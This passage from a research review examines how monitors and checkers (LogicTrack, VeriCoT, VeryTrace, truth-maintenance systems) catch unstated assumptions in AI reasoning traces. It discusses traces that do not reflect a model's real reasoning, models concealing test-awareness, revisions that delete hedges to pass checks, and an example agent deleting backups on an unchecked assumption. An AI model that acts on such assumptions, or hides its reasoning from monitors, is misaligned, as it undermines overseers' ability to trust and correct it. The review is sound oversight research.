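| Multi-step stories | 1.14 | 1.05 |

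The difference is large for common sense and small for science and stories. It remains among correct answers. Of the correct common-sense answers, 12.5% of the early-commitment traces contained a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the others. The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning before it. On the law questions, unsupported claims, the category closest to an open assumption, were 2.2 times as common in early-commitment traces as in the others. But the effect on the less common types of flaw varied between sets of questions.

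A model may know an answer early because it recognizes an easy question, so early commitment is not necessarily a fault, but a developer could use it to choose which traces to read closely. However, the method does not locate the assumption, and it requires stopping the model partway through, which someone who has only the finished text cannot do. Gai and colleagues also rewarded models during training for becoming confident gradually, which raised accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle by 42 percentage points and reduced flawed reasoning by 48.

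Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, claim that longer reasoning can itself cause overconfidence, but their data do not support this. They suggest that a model's first few words commit it to a hypothesis and that later text adds confidence without adding accuracy. They tested only one model, Llama-3.1-8B, at several lengths of reasoning on 47 trick questions, and could score only 42% of the responses. The model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 49 percentage points when it did not reason and by about 25 points when it reasoned at greatest length.

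Their argument depends on a different measure, calibration error, which rose from 0.044 without reasoning to 0.104 with a little reasoning. Calibration error is the average size of the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. It cannot be smaller than the overall gap, which was 0.49, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong.

### Whether the trace shows what the model relied on

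The main objection to all these studies is that a trace may not show how the model reached its answer. Lee and colleagues tested this by hiding one step at a time from a model and measuring how much this changed its predictions for the wording of a later step. If the trace reflected the model's working, hiding a premise should have changed the predictions for the steps inferred from it. The measurements predicted the links in the graphs no better than choosing the nearest earlier steps did.

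The researchers checked 30 of the strongest measured effects that had no matching link. Labelling errors explained 23% of them, and in the rest the two steps were unrelated or only distantly related. The two methods disagree, but this doesn't show that the text is misleading, because the measurement may be too crude. Lee and colleagues note that other researchers have trained a tool to recover logical links from a model's internal states on artificial problems.

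*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) found that a model's written reasoning may leave out things that influenced its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when nine open-weight models settled on an answer internally with when their written reasoning reached it. The two often differed, most commonly because the model kept writing after it had settled on an answer. A monitor might therefore waste effort checking an assumption that appears only in this later text and had no effect on the answer.

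Asking a model for an explanation afterwards may introduce new errors. In one of Gai and colleagues' training runs, a small model learned to skip its reasoning and write only the answers to arithmetic puzzles. When the researchers told it to write out its thinking, it solved 59 of 100 puzzles and made 169 reasoning errors. A model that had kept writing its reasoning throughout training solved 98 and made two errors.

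The most exact measurements come from Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They trained small models on artificial word problems for which a program can identify exactly which quantities each step should use. Every training trace was valid, but on the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace.

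More than half of those invalid traces contained no mistakes in form or arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. For example, a step might need the number of salivary glands in each manatee but use the number of manatees in each salt marsh, when both are 21. The result is correct, but the argument depends on an irrelevant quantity, which a reader who checks only the numbers would miss.

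The researchers then trained another model on traces in which they had shuffled a tenth of the words and symbols. It solved 60% of the hardest problems, about as many as the model trained on clean data, but none of the traces it wrote were valid. Written steps can evidently help a model find an answer without forming an argument for it. These were tiny models trained on a single task, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, and Puduppully and colleagues do not claim to have measured what happened inside the models.

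The objection matters less than it first appears for a forgotten supposition, because the fault is in the argument as written. An argument that assumes a backup exists, without checking, does not support deletion, even if the agent had a better reason that it did not write down. A flag should therefore mean that the argument does not establish its conclusion, not that the conclusion is false. In Puduppully and colleagues' experiment, it would have been right to flag any of the invalid traces, because the argument was invalid even though the answer was correct.

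A clean trace is harder to interpret. If an argument is complete and someone has checked its premises, it supports its conclusion even if the model guessed. But most written reasoning has gaps, and readers often fill them by trusting the writer. An influence that the model never mentioned could then matter a great deal.

Research on monitors supports treating these as separate questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied open-weight models that received a hint from a supposed authority. A monitor could tell which answers had changed, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact cause. In a second study, on security vulnerabilities, they found internal evidence of what influenced the model, but a monitor did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. *Does Out-of-Sight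 Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) reports that monitors reading the trace could match a tool that examined internal states at detecting reliance on a hint when the hint produced a visible mismatch in the reasoning, as it did in mathematics. Similarly, a monitor reading the trace can see an open assumption only if the model has written it down.

### Looking for unstated assumptions inside the model

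Unstated assumptions may become more common as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's traces are harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The five models in *ReasoningFlow* are older, so newer models might write down fewer of their assumptions than these did.

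Researchers are therefore trying to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that trains two copies of a model together. One describes the internal activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. A description that allows a good reconstruction must carry information about the original activity. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

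Such a belief can be an open assumption that the trace never mentions. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their findings with independent methods. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe another tool in *Circuits Updates* that reads concepts from a model's intermediate layers and finds unstated intermediate results more reliably than its predecessors.

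None of these projects has tested whether such tools can find open assumptions. A tool might show that an agent represents the idea of a complete backup, but the agent would do so whether it had checked the backup, assumed it was complete or doubted that it was. To catch the mistake, a monitor would have to distinguish these cases and show that the decision to delete depended on the idea.

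## Trials of checkers that ask what each step relies on

Since 2023, researchers have built several programs that check written reasoning one step at a time, identifying what each step relies on and testing whether the step follows. These checkers are fairly good at testing steps but much weaker at testing premises. None of their trials measured how often a checker catches a supposition that the reasoner forgot to discharge.

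### From whole arguments to single steps

The simplest approach is to give a language model a whole argument and ask whether it is correct. In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 approved nearly all the sound arguments in six datasets, but also nearly all the faulty ones. They designed a format called Natural Program, in which the model numbers its premises and cites the ones behind each step, so that a checker can examine each step with only its premises. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) used a theorem-proving program, Peano, as the checker. Its tool, LogicGuide, has the model write each inference formally before putting it into words, and Peano certifies the formal version. But the model still has to translate the problem for Peano, and nothing guarantees that it interprets the problem correctly.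 In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) introduced PARC, which needs no special format because a model goes through an ordinary solution and identifies the earlier steps that each step needs. Checking each step against only those premises made error identification 6 to 16 percentage points more accurate.

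Natural Program lets a step use common knowledge that the premises don't list. For example, a solution may multiply by 30 to get a total for November without stating that November has 30 days. The checker can still reject a step that uses 29 days, because the length of November is in the model's training data. Whether last night's backup is complete is not, so the checker couldn't catch a false assumption about the backup in the same way.

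PARC also introduced a category, the accumulation error, for a step that is valid in itself but relies on an earlier mistake. The program finds these errors by following the premise links. It could follow the same links to find every step that relies on an unchecked assumption, which would give something close to a dependency set. But PARC has no rule for discharging assumptions, so if it marked the opening supposition of a proof by contradiction as a mistake, it would count the correct conclusion as an accumulation error.

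The method depends on finding all the premises, since a sound step can look unsupported if one is missing. On competition math problems, Llama 3.1 70B found 97% of the labeled premises, but 30% of the premises it named were not in the labels. If the method were used to track assumptions, those extra premises would make the dependency sets too large.

### LogicTrack

In September 2026, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, presented a system that checks each step before the model writes the next one. It works as follows:

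1. The model writes a step in three parts. The context lists the given premises and earlier conclusions that the step uses. The explanation adds background knowledge and implicit assumptions, such as "a father is a parent". The conclusion is the new claim.
2. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, translates all three parts into logical formulas.
3. A program called Z3 tests whether the context, the explanation and the denial of the conclusion can all be true together. If they can't, the conclusion follows.
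4. GPT-4o-mini also judges whether the premises fit the problem and whether any added common knowledge is acceptable.
5. If the step scores well enough on both tests, the model continues. Otherwise it receives a short description of the failure and tries again.

LogicTrack tests both the step and its premises, but it tests the premises less strictly. Z3 accepts a conclusion only if it follows from the formulas, while the judge is instructed to flag only direct and unambiguous conflicts with the given premises. "The backup is complete" does not conflict with a request to free up space, so it would probably pass if the agent listed it as an explanation. The reasoning model's instructions are stricter. They limit explanations to links of meaning, such as synonyms, and forbid using explanations to fill logical gaps, so a model that followed them could not list the backup claim as an explanation.

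If the translation is malformed, GPT-4o-mini translates the step again, and after several failures LogicTrack counts the step as unverifiable. If Z3 can't decide whether the conclusion follows, the step gets partial credit. After two attempts at a step, LogicTrack accepts the better one so that the model can finish. This is reasonable for answering test questions, but an agent about to delete files should stop instead.

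Hu and colleagues tested seven mostly small models on eight datasets, including logic puzzles, science questions and tax law. The baseline was the same model with the same instructions but no checking.

| Model | Right answers, baseline | Right answers, LogicTrack | Right with every step verified, baseline | Right with every step verified, LogicTrack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.0% | 81.1% | 19.4% | 27.3% |
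| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% | 78.5% | 21.5% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 68.5% | 70.4% | 26.1% | 39.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% | 56.8% | 9.2% | 32.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.6% | 52.8% | 18.4% | 29.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.3% | 70.6% | 16.3% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.0% | 75.1% | 23.8% | 41.4% |

On average, the share of right answers with every step verified rose by 17 percentage points, while the share of right answers rose by only 3. The 17-point rise is hard to interpret because the solver that measured the steps also chose which ones to keep. Some of the rise may reflect steps that are easier to translate rather than better reasoning. GPT-4o-mini's large gain in right answers is partly due to an odd result on the e-SNLI dataset, where its score rose from 86% to 100% although no other model scored above 69%.

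Hu and colleagues further trained three of the models on examples in which LogicTrack had rejected a step and the model had corrected it. Without any checker running, Llama 3.1 8B then answered 68% of questions correctly and Mistral 7B 63%, both about 13 points above their baselines. But the share of steps that failed verification did not fall, going from 42% to 43% for Llama and from 38% to 46% for Mistral. Higher accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to support its steps.

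On the tax-law questions, the researchers also tried each half of the score alone. Judging only the premises raised the share of right answers by about 11 points for both GPT-4o-mini and Llama. Testing only the steps raised it by 13 points for GPT-4o-mini and 10 for Llama. So a lenient check of the premises helped about as much as a strict check of the logic.

Hu and colleagues do not report how much time or money their method takes. Each attempt at a step needs at least a translation, a run of Z3 and a judgement, in addition to the reasoning itself.

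### VeriCoT and the backup example

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *VERICOT*, check a finished trace and supply the premises that the model left out. VeriCoT keeps a growing set of established statements, and for each new step it does the following:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula. If it cannot do so after several tries, VeriCoT labels the step untranslatable.
2. Z3 compares the formula with the established statements. If they contradict it, the label is contradiction. If they entail it, the step passes.
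3. If they do neither, a language model looks for further premises in the source text or in common knowledge. VeriCoT discards any that contradict the established statements.
4. If the remaining premises are enough to entail the step, it passes and they join the list. Otherwise the label is ungrounded.

A language model can then check whether the source text supports the supplied premises attributed to it and whether those drawn from common knowledge are acceptable.

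Suppose the backup agent writes "The backup is complete, so the company can restore every record, so deleting the old copies is safe." Its only source is the user's request to free up space. Neither that request nor common knowledge entails the first formula, B, which represents the claim that this backup is complete. VeriCoT should therefore label B ungrounded, correctly identifying where the unsupported claim enters the reasoning.

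If the source also includes a log entry showing that the backup job finished at 3 a.m., the result could be quite different:

| Step | Premises that VeriCoT might supply | Source |
|---|---|---|
| B: the backup is complete | The backup job finished at 3 a.m. | log |
| | A finished job leaves a complete backup. | common knowledge |
| R: the company can restore every record | A company can restore every record from a complete backup. | common knowledge |
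| S: deleting the old copies is safe | Deletion is safe if the company can restore every record. | common knowledge |

All three steps now pass. The weak assumption still appears, but as a listed premise rather than an error. A user who reads the list can ask whether the disk filled up during the job, but a judge model might approve the premise because finished jobs usually leave complete backups. The list also depends on which premises the model chooses, because a gap in an argument can be filled in many ways.

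The result also depends on whether the translator turns "since" into "if", as it might when an agent writes "since the backup is complete, deletion is safe". In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, one step in the trace is that since the tiger visits the mouse, and anything that visits the mouse makes it big, the mouse is big. VeriCoT translated this as "if the tiger visits the mouse and the rule holds, the mouse is big", which is true in every situation. It translated the next two steps the same way, including the final answer that the mouse visits the rabbit, and passed all three.

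The trace failed only because an earlier step included an unnecessary claim about which animals eat each other. Without that claim, the trace would have passed, even though the checker never tested whether the mouse visits the rabbit. The same method turns "since B, S" into "if B then S". The translator adds the "if" that the agent wrongly left out, so the checker approves a conditional that the agent never wrote. To prevent this, a checker should translate the final answer as a plain statement and test whether it follows from the accepted premises.

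An explicit "suppose the backup is complete" causes a different problem, because VeriCoT keeps all its statements in one set and has no rule for ending a supposition. If the translator enters B as a statement, VeriCoT will flag it even when the agent is about to refute it. If the translator instead makes B a condition of the following steps, R becomes "if B then R" and passes. If the agent then concludes S without that condition, S would lack support, and VeriCoT would start searching for B at the step where the agent dropped it.

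### What VeriCoT's verdicts are worth

Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and tax law (SARA). The last column below follows from their published figures.

| Dataset | Traces that passed | Right answers among passes | Right answers among failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45% | 94% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25% | 84% | 80% |
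| SARA | 15% | 87% | 79% |

A pass is good evidence of a right answer on the logic puzzles, whose rules are all in the text. On the other two datasets, answers were nearly as likely to be right when their reasoning failed as when it passed. Many of these flags may still be justified, since an argument can reach a true conclusion without establishing it. But a reviewer of the tax questions would see 85% of traces flagged, and about four in five of the flagged answers would be right.

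The other methods that Feng and colleagues tried passed even fewer traces. Explanation-Refiner, an earlier system that repairs explanations with a theorem prover, passed 15% of the puzzle traces and 2% of the biomedical ones. When VeriCoT could not supply premises, it passed 3% of traces on each of those datasets and under 1% on tax law. Similarly, the conclusions in Hitchcock's samples of scholarly and radio arguments rarely followed from the stated premises alone.

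A language model judged 84% to 93% of the common-knowledge premises acceptable, depending on the dataset, but only 77% to 81% necessary. A user might therefore waste time checking the roughly one-fifth that were unnecessary. These figures are one model's judgments of another model's premises.

VeriCoT can send its findings back to the reasoning model so that the model can revise its argument. When the feedback included the judge's comments, these revisions raised the pass rate by 8 to 15 points, while the share of right answers changed by −2 to +1 points. Two of the published revisions suggest why the pass rate improved so much more.

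In a tax case, VeriCoT could not translate a step that mentioned possible "jurisdictional implications", because its logic cannot express what might be true. The model deleted the step, and the revised argument passed. The answer did not depend on that remark, but "the backup should be complete" also expresses a possibility, and a monitor needs to see it. A model that learns to remove such sentences will pass more often and reveal fewer assumptions.

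The other case asked whether connexin hemichannels, a type of pore in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. VeriCoT found a contradiction between a 1,000-dalton limit on molecules passing through these pores and a claim that much heavier drug molecules do pass through. The revised argument passed the check, but its formulas still contain both the limit and a claim that heavy molecules can pass through one kind of hemichannel. The formulas are consistent only because they don't include the obvious fact that heavy molecules exist. A consistency check can therefore pass a set of formulas that would become contradictory if one such fact were added.

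VeriCoT's main limitation, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, is that it can prove a translated argument follows from its listed premises but cannot guarantee that the translation or the premises are correct.

### VeryTrace

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, June 2026) turns a trace into something like a computer program. Every step has a type, such as calculating, assuming or deducing. The software redoes the calculations, and a language model checks the steps that require an understanding of meaning.

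One model first extracts the facts and constraints from the problem without seeing the trace, so it can't invent context to justify the trace's mistakes. The next stage partly undoes this sensible precaution, because the translator has instructions to add any further assumptions it finds in the trace. VeryTrace defines assumptions as truths that hold throughout the reasoning, so "Suppose the backup is complete" would become a permanent part of the context. VeryTrace checks only that a step making an assumption is consistent with the context, so B would pass, and S would appear to follow.

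None of the rules in VeryTrace's small library discharges an assumption. The system could therefore approve the faulty backup argument. It could also reject a good proof by contradiction, because such a proof supposes something inconsistent with the facts.

VeryTrace improves answers. With Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking in every role, success at planning a robot's route rose from 60% to 89%. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the score rose from 25 to 27. On questions about family relationships, it rose from 36% to 70%, but Chain-of-Verification, a simpler method in which the model questions its own draft, did just as well. These gains took up to five rounds of checking and repair, with more checks per round for longer traces.

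In a separate test on school mathematics, the checker wrongly rejected 11.4% of sound solutions and wrongly accepted 9.7% of faulty ones. Zhong and colleagues also had a model rate how faithfully VeryTrace had translated 400 planning traces. The ratings averaged 7.7 out of 10 when the checker's verdict was correct and 7.6 when it was wrong, a difference too small to help a user tell which verdicts to distrust.

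### A monitor that lets guesses pass

*Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) describes a monitor that reads a trace as the model writes it. At each blank line, the monitor receives the problem and all the steps so far. It checks the newest step for nine kinds of error, quotes any faulty words and can stop the model. It does not translate the steps into logic, so hedged sentences cause it no difficulty. But rereading the trace at every step takes a lot of computation. For 100 steps of equal length, the monitor reads the equivalent of 5,050 steps.

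The test set contained 450 faulty traces, many from models that had been deliberately misled. With Gemini 3 Flash as the monitor, the system identified the first faulty step in 87% of them. A model trained to score mathematical steps identified it in 68%, and a prompt that looked for factual errors did so in 36%. Detection was weakest for missing constraints, the category closest to an unstated assumption, in which a model ignores a condition in the problem without saying so. Gemini found 42% of these, and no version of the monitor found more than 52%.

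Giving Gemini the list of nine error types raised the share of traces it caught in which the model's reasoning went in circles from 2% to 94%. The list doesn't include using a supposition as an established fact, although a monitor might report that as a logical fallacy. Adding it to the list would be a simple experiment.

The monitor is instructed not to flag speculation, hypotheses or questions unless the model presents them as definite false conclusions. This is a good rule when a guess first appears. An agent that writes "maybe the backup is complete" goes wrong only if it later writes "the company can restore every record" without having checked the backup.

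Two details of the instructions make that later mistake easy to miss. First, the monitor is told to judge only the current step. It can see the earlier guess but keeps no record that it was a guess, so it has to find the sentence and interpret it again every time a later step relies on it. Second, the exception covers false conclusions, but "deletion is safe" may well be true. The agent's mistake is relying on it without having established it. To catch this reliably, a monitor would need a lasting record of the guesses and the steps that use them.

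### How false alarms add up

A checker that judges every step has many chances to be wrong about a sound trace. If it wrongly flags each step with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a checker wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, a sound 100-step trace has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. The last column below uses 456 steps, the average length of QwQ-32B's mathematics traces in *ReasoningFlow*.

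| False alarms per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 456 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 37% |

To keep the chance at 5% over 100 steps, the checker could wrongly flag only about one step in 2,000.

Wang and colleagues' monitor raised false alarms on 2 of 193 sound traces, or about 1%, but with so few traces the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4%. The traces were solutions to mathematics problems, which can be much shorter than an agent's work. If these solutions averaged ten steps, the same monitor would wrongly flag about 10% of sound 100-step traces.

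False alarms may also cluster, in which case the formula would overestimate how many traces get flagged. For example, a checker might misread one unusual style of writing and handle everything else well. If all the false alarms occur in one trace in ten, on 20% of its steps, the average is still 2% per step, but only about 10% of 100-step traces get a flag.

Developers can also reduce the number of judgements. If only 20 of the 100 steps lead to the conclusion, checking just those lowers the chance of a false alarm from 87% to 33%. Checking only the marked assumptions, which average about five per trace, lowers it to 10%. Both methods miss anything they don't select, such as an unstated assumption or a step whose link to the conclusion the program failed to find.

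Software that redoes calculations avoids a language model's errors of judgement, but its usefulness depends on the subject. In VeryTrace, it carried out 81% of the checks on calculation steps in competition mathematics, but 3% in questions about families. Most of an argument about a backup would be more like the questions about families.

Adding a second checker helps if its errors are independent of the first's. If each checker wrongly flags 2% of steps and an alarm requires both, the false alarm rate falls to 0.04% per step, or 4% for the whole trace. But if each catches 90% of real faults, the two together would catch only 81%. Two runs of the same model would share many mistakes, so they would remove fewer false alarms than this calculation suggests.

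For an agent, the monitor could run a check only just before each action that cannot be undone. With three such checks, each with a 2% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 6%, however long the trace is. But each check would have to cover everything the action relies on, which would make it harder and probably push its error rate above 2%.

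## Systems that withdraw conclusions when an assumption fails

Agents may work for hours or days, and an assumption that held when somebody checked it can fail later. Suppose the backup agent restores every record in a test on Monday and notes that deleting the old copies is safe. On Wednesday an engineer destroys the backup's encryption key and mentions this in a message about something else. On Friday a user asks the agent to go ahead with the deletion. A monitor that checked Monday's reasoning would have been right to pass it, but the note became false on Wednesday even though nobody edited it.

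Withdrawing a conclusion is a separate task from detecting what it assumes. A system has to record what each conclusion rests on, detect when one of those assumptions fails, and find every conclusion that the failure affects. Programs have been able to do the last step since the 1970s, if they have correct links between conclusions and their grounds. Without outside help, language models tend to keep their conclusions. *Graph of States* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that models working on problems such as diagnosis often persist with a wrong hypothesis because the evidence against it is rarely clear enough to make them abandon it.

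### Truth maintenance

In 1979 Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that works alongside a second program that makes inferences. The second program reports each inference, and the truth maintenance system stores it as a justification, which links a belief to the beliefs that support it. According to the summary in de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986), every belief in Doyle's system is either "in", meaning currently believed, or "out". A belief is in if at least one of its justifications holds. A belief that is out has no support in the system, but it isn't necessarily false.

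A justification can also require some beliefs to be out, meaning not currently accepted. For example, the system might treat the backup as complete as long as it has no error report. If a report arrives, the system withdraws that conclusion and any others that have no other support. The system also rejects circular support. If the only reason to accept that the backup is complete is that the company can restore every record, and the only reason to accept that is that the backup is complete, the system accepts neither.

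When beliefs contradict each other, Doyle's system traces the contradiction back to the assumptions behind it and gives one of them up. Choosing which one to give up is hard. Logicians have since worked out principles for revising beliefs rationally, but *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) reports that following them exactly is computationally intractable in the worst case. An agent that learns a key was destroyed has an easier problem, because it knows which assumption failed.

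Doyle's system holds only one set of beliefs at a time, so it can't easily compare what would follow from different assumptions. De Kleer's alternative gives every statement a label, which lists the minimal sets of assumptions from which it can be derived. Suppose the agent makes three assumptions: the backup is complete (B), the company still has the key (K), and a second server holds the same records (M). It can conclude that the company can restore every record (R) either from B and K together or from M alone. It then infers from R that deletion is safe (S).

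| Statement | Label at first | Label after B fails |
|---|---|---|
| B | {B} | empty |
| K | {K} | {K} |
| M | {M} | {M} |
| R | {B, K}, {M} | {M} |
| S | {B, K}, {M} | {M} |

The set {B, M} is also enough to derive S, but the label omits it because {M} is enough on its own. Three assumptions allow 2³ = 8 combinations, including the empty one, and S holds in the five that include {B, K} or {M}. To check whether S holds in a given combination, the program only has to test whether the combination includes one of the sets in the label.

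If an engineer finds that the backup is incomplete, the system records {B} as an excluded set, which de Kleer calls a nogood, and deletes every set containing B from the labels. S still holds because of the second server. If M failed too, the label of S would be empty and the agent would have to withdraw S. A single proof's dependency set, as logicians compute it, couldn't show that S would still hold without B, because it covers only one way of deriving S.

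Labels also limit the effect of a contradiction. Suppose we learn from the logs that B and M cannot both be true, but not which is false. The system then excludes {B, M}. S keeps both of its sets because neither contains both assumptions. Only conclusions that need both, such as "there are two good copies", lose their support.

Labels can grow exponentially. Suppose deletion is safe only if the company can recover each of 20 groups of records, and each group has its own backup and second copy. That makes 40 assumptions and 41 justifications. But every minimal set includes one of the two copies for each group, so the label of S contains 2²⁰ sets, more than a million. With 10 groups it would contain 1,024. Doyle's system would store only the justifications and one status for each belief. The new systems for language models mostly do the same, storing the links and searching them on demand.

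### Checking each message against what still stands

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for conversations with language models. For each message, a language model called the Interpreter chooses among eight operations, such as observing, hypothesizing, supporting, undermining and revising, and identifies the claims involved. An ordinary program then updates a map that shows what each claim rests on and whether it is active, weakened, abandoned or resolved. To check a proposed message, the program starts from the message's claim and follows the links back through the claims it rests on. The message passes if every claim along the way is active or resolved.

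In the backup example, the engineer's message on Wednesday should change the status of the assumption "the company still has the key" to abandoned. Friday's conclusion, "deletion is safe", would then fail the check, as long as the map linked it to that assumption.

He and colleagues tested the program on 64 scenarios, giving it the correct links and asking which later steps would lose support if a particular premise failed. It found exactly the right steps in all 64, while a version that followed only one link at a time did so in 13. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when given just the relevant chain, and 61 when given the whole case file of about 51,000 tokens. The program's advantage here is mainly speed, since a query takes less than half a microsecond.

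The map also helps models answer questions. On a benchmark that feeds models a stream of facts and later replaces more than a third of those facts, five models answered 4% to 13% of multi-step questions correctly with an ordinary search of the stream, and 64% to 74% with the map. On a second benchmark, which changes the premises of an argument seven times, the best model judged the conclusion correctly after every change in only 35% of cases, so models can evidently still reason badly from the right premises.

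A message can pass the check even if nobody has established the claims behind it, as long as nobody has withdrawn them. The program by He and colleagues marks a hypothesis as active as soon as someone proposes it. If the agent says "maybe the backup is complete" and later concludes that deletion is safe, the conclusion passes unless someone has challenged the guess. The checker would therefore miss the original backup mistake. To catch it, the program would have to record which operation introduced each claim and reject conclusions that rest on untested hypotheses.

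### Updating stored memories

Many agents keep notes between sessions, and a new fact can make several notes out of date at once. *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each note one of four states. When new evidence arrives, a language model decides which notes the evidence directly replaces, and a program marks them as superseded. The program then follows links from the superseded notes, marking the notes they supported as needing verification and notes about decisions that used those notes as historical only. PACMI deletes nothing, so the agent can still answer questions about the past. A simpler method that rewrote notes in place answered only 42% of such questions correctly.

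On 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best alternative made 29. The whole difference came from questions that relied on an outdated fact, such as a request for restaurants near a home the user has left. However, following the links may have contributed little. Without that step, PACMI made 11 errors, and the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.057). By contrast, removing a separate check for outdated assumptions in the question raised PACMI's errors on the 100 questions with such assumptions from 3 to 50.

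Wang and colleagues offer a good explanation: each case had only six old notes, and the model could see up to five entries at once, so it nearly always saw the new evidence directly. An agent with thousands of notes would depend much more on the links.

PACMI found every affected note, but the benchmark's annotations supplied the links between notes, and every case had the same chain of three notes. The perfect score therefore shows only that the program correctly follows the links it is given. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the decisive experiment, not yet run, would compare correct links, links inferred by a model, and links with deliberate errors.

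### Conclusions with a second source of support

A system can also withdraw too much. In the worked example, S still held without B because the second server was enough. PACMI's benchmark has no linked notes that should be kept for this kind of reason. The map from He and colleagues can represent two routes to a claim only if the Interpreter records each as a separate argument. If the Interpreter adds M as further support for an existing claim, the program treats M as one more requirement, so extra evidence makes the claim easier to overturn.

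In *Learning When to Withdraw*, Abouzahra (2026) tested whether language models can work out which planned actions, such as purchase orders, to withdraw when events remove some of the evidence or permission behind them. Every prompt listed the links between the actions and their support, and explained the rules with worked examples. Even so, three small models without special training withdrew at most 6% of the actions they should have. Versions of one of them trained on the task withdrew 46% to 86%.

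A model trained without examples of actions that had alternative support wrongly withdrew 26 of the 34 actions that still had some. Models trained with such examples wrongly withdrew at most one. They also withdrew more of the permissions that depended on a cancelled permission, but kept fewer of those that were independent of it. Abouzahra trained each version only once, on a model with 3 billion parameters, so larger or newer models may do better. But a short program can compute the correct answers in this environment. When a system has the links, it should use a program to follow them instead of a model.

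### When a model has to find the links

He et al. measured how much accuracy their checker lost when the Interpreter had to extract every update from raw text. The loss was at most 2.3 percentage points on both question-answering benchmarks, and some models did slightly better. The Interpreter recorded 4,355 of the 4,361 changes that removed a relevant premise. However, these benchmarks present updates as separate edits or numbered facts, which are probably much easier to recognize than a remark in a long conversation.

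The Interpreter did less well on a 13-turn conversation in which three engineers debug a fault. With the fullest instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 scored an F1 of 0.91 at identifying the operations, and the weakest model scored 0.59. On the four turns that changed which claims stood, the scores fell to 0.83 and 0.47. These scores cover only the operations, so they don't measure how often the Interpreter linked a claim to the right grounds. On long open-ended conversations, the checker raised the score for answers that depended on a revised premise from just 0.20 to 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, and made no clear difference to other answers.

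The most informative experiment is in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team with the same first author as *PACMI*. The paper simulates agents that publish software, datasets and similar objects. Each object depends on others, such as the key that signs it, and fails if any of them fails. The paper's system, Tether, has a language model record every passed check along with what the check depends on. When the agent later reads its notes, a program marks a pass as unsettled if anything it depends on has failed or has a newer version.

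When users stated the links in the same session as the check, the model recorded 2,574 of 2,578 correctly. Of 1,364 objects that failed because of something they depended on, the agent published 4 when it used Tether and 844 when it used the same kind of memory without links. Tether also needed 37% fewer checks than rechecking everything. When the agent without links trusted an outdated pass instead of rechecking, it published 199 of 318 failing objects even though a note about the failed dependency was in view.

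Performance fell sharply when users stated the links at some other time:

| When the user stated the links | Links that the model recorded | Failing dependents that the agent published |
|---|---|---|
| In the same session as the check | 100% | 0.6% |
| One checking session earlier | 84% | 9.4% |
| Two checking sessions later | 66% | 22.1% |

A model can easily fail to record a link that arrives late, because it has to attach the link to an old note that may not be in view. Across all three timings, the agent published 1 of the 370 failing objects whose chain of links was complete, but 40 of the 81 with a link missing. Supplying the true links cut the overall share of failing objects published from 9.1% to 0.2%, so nearly all of these errors came from failing to record links.

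Longer chains are more likely to be missing a link. If a model misses each link with probability *p*, independently of the others, a chain of *d* links is complete with probability (1 − *p*)ᵈ. If *p* is 10%, a three-link chain is complete 73% of the time and a ten-link chain only 35% of the time. Even if a model found 97% of the links, as PARC did with the premises of mathematical solutions, about a quarter of ten-link chains would be missing at least one.

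Correct links also don't help if nobody notices that an assumption has failed. When a weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, kept the notes, the agent published 30% of the failing dependents. About half of these errors came from missing links and half from failures the model never recorded. It missed 22% of the failures that users mentioned in passing, compared with 1.7% for the model in the main experiment. The engineer's remark about the encryption key is an example of such a passing mention.

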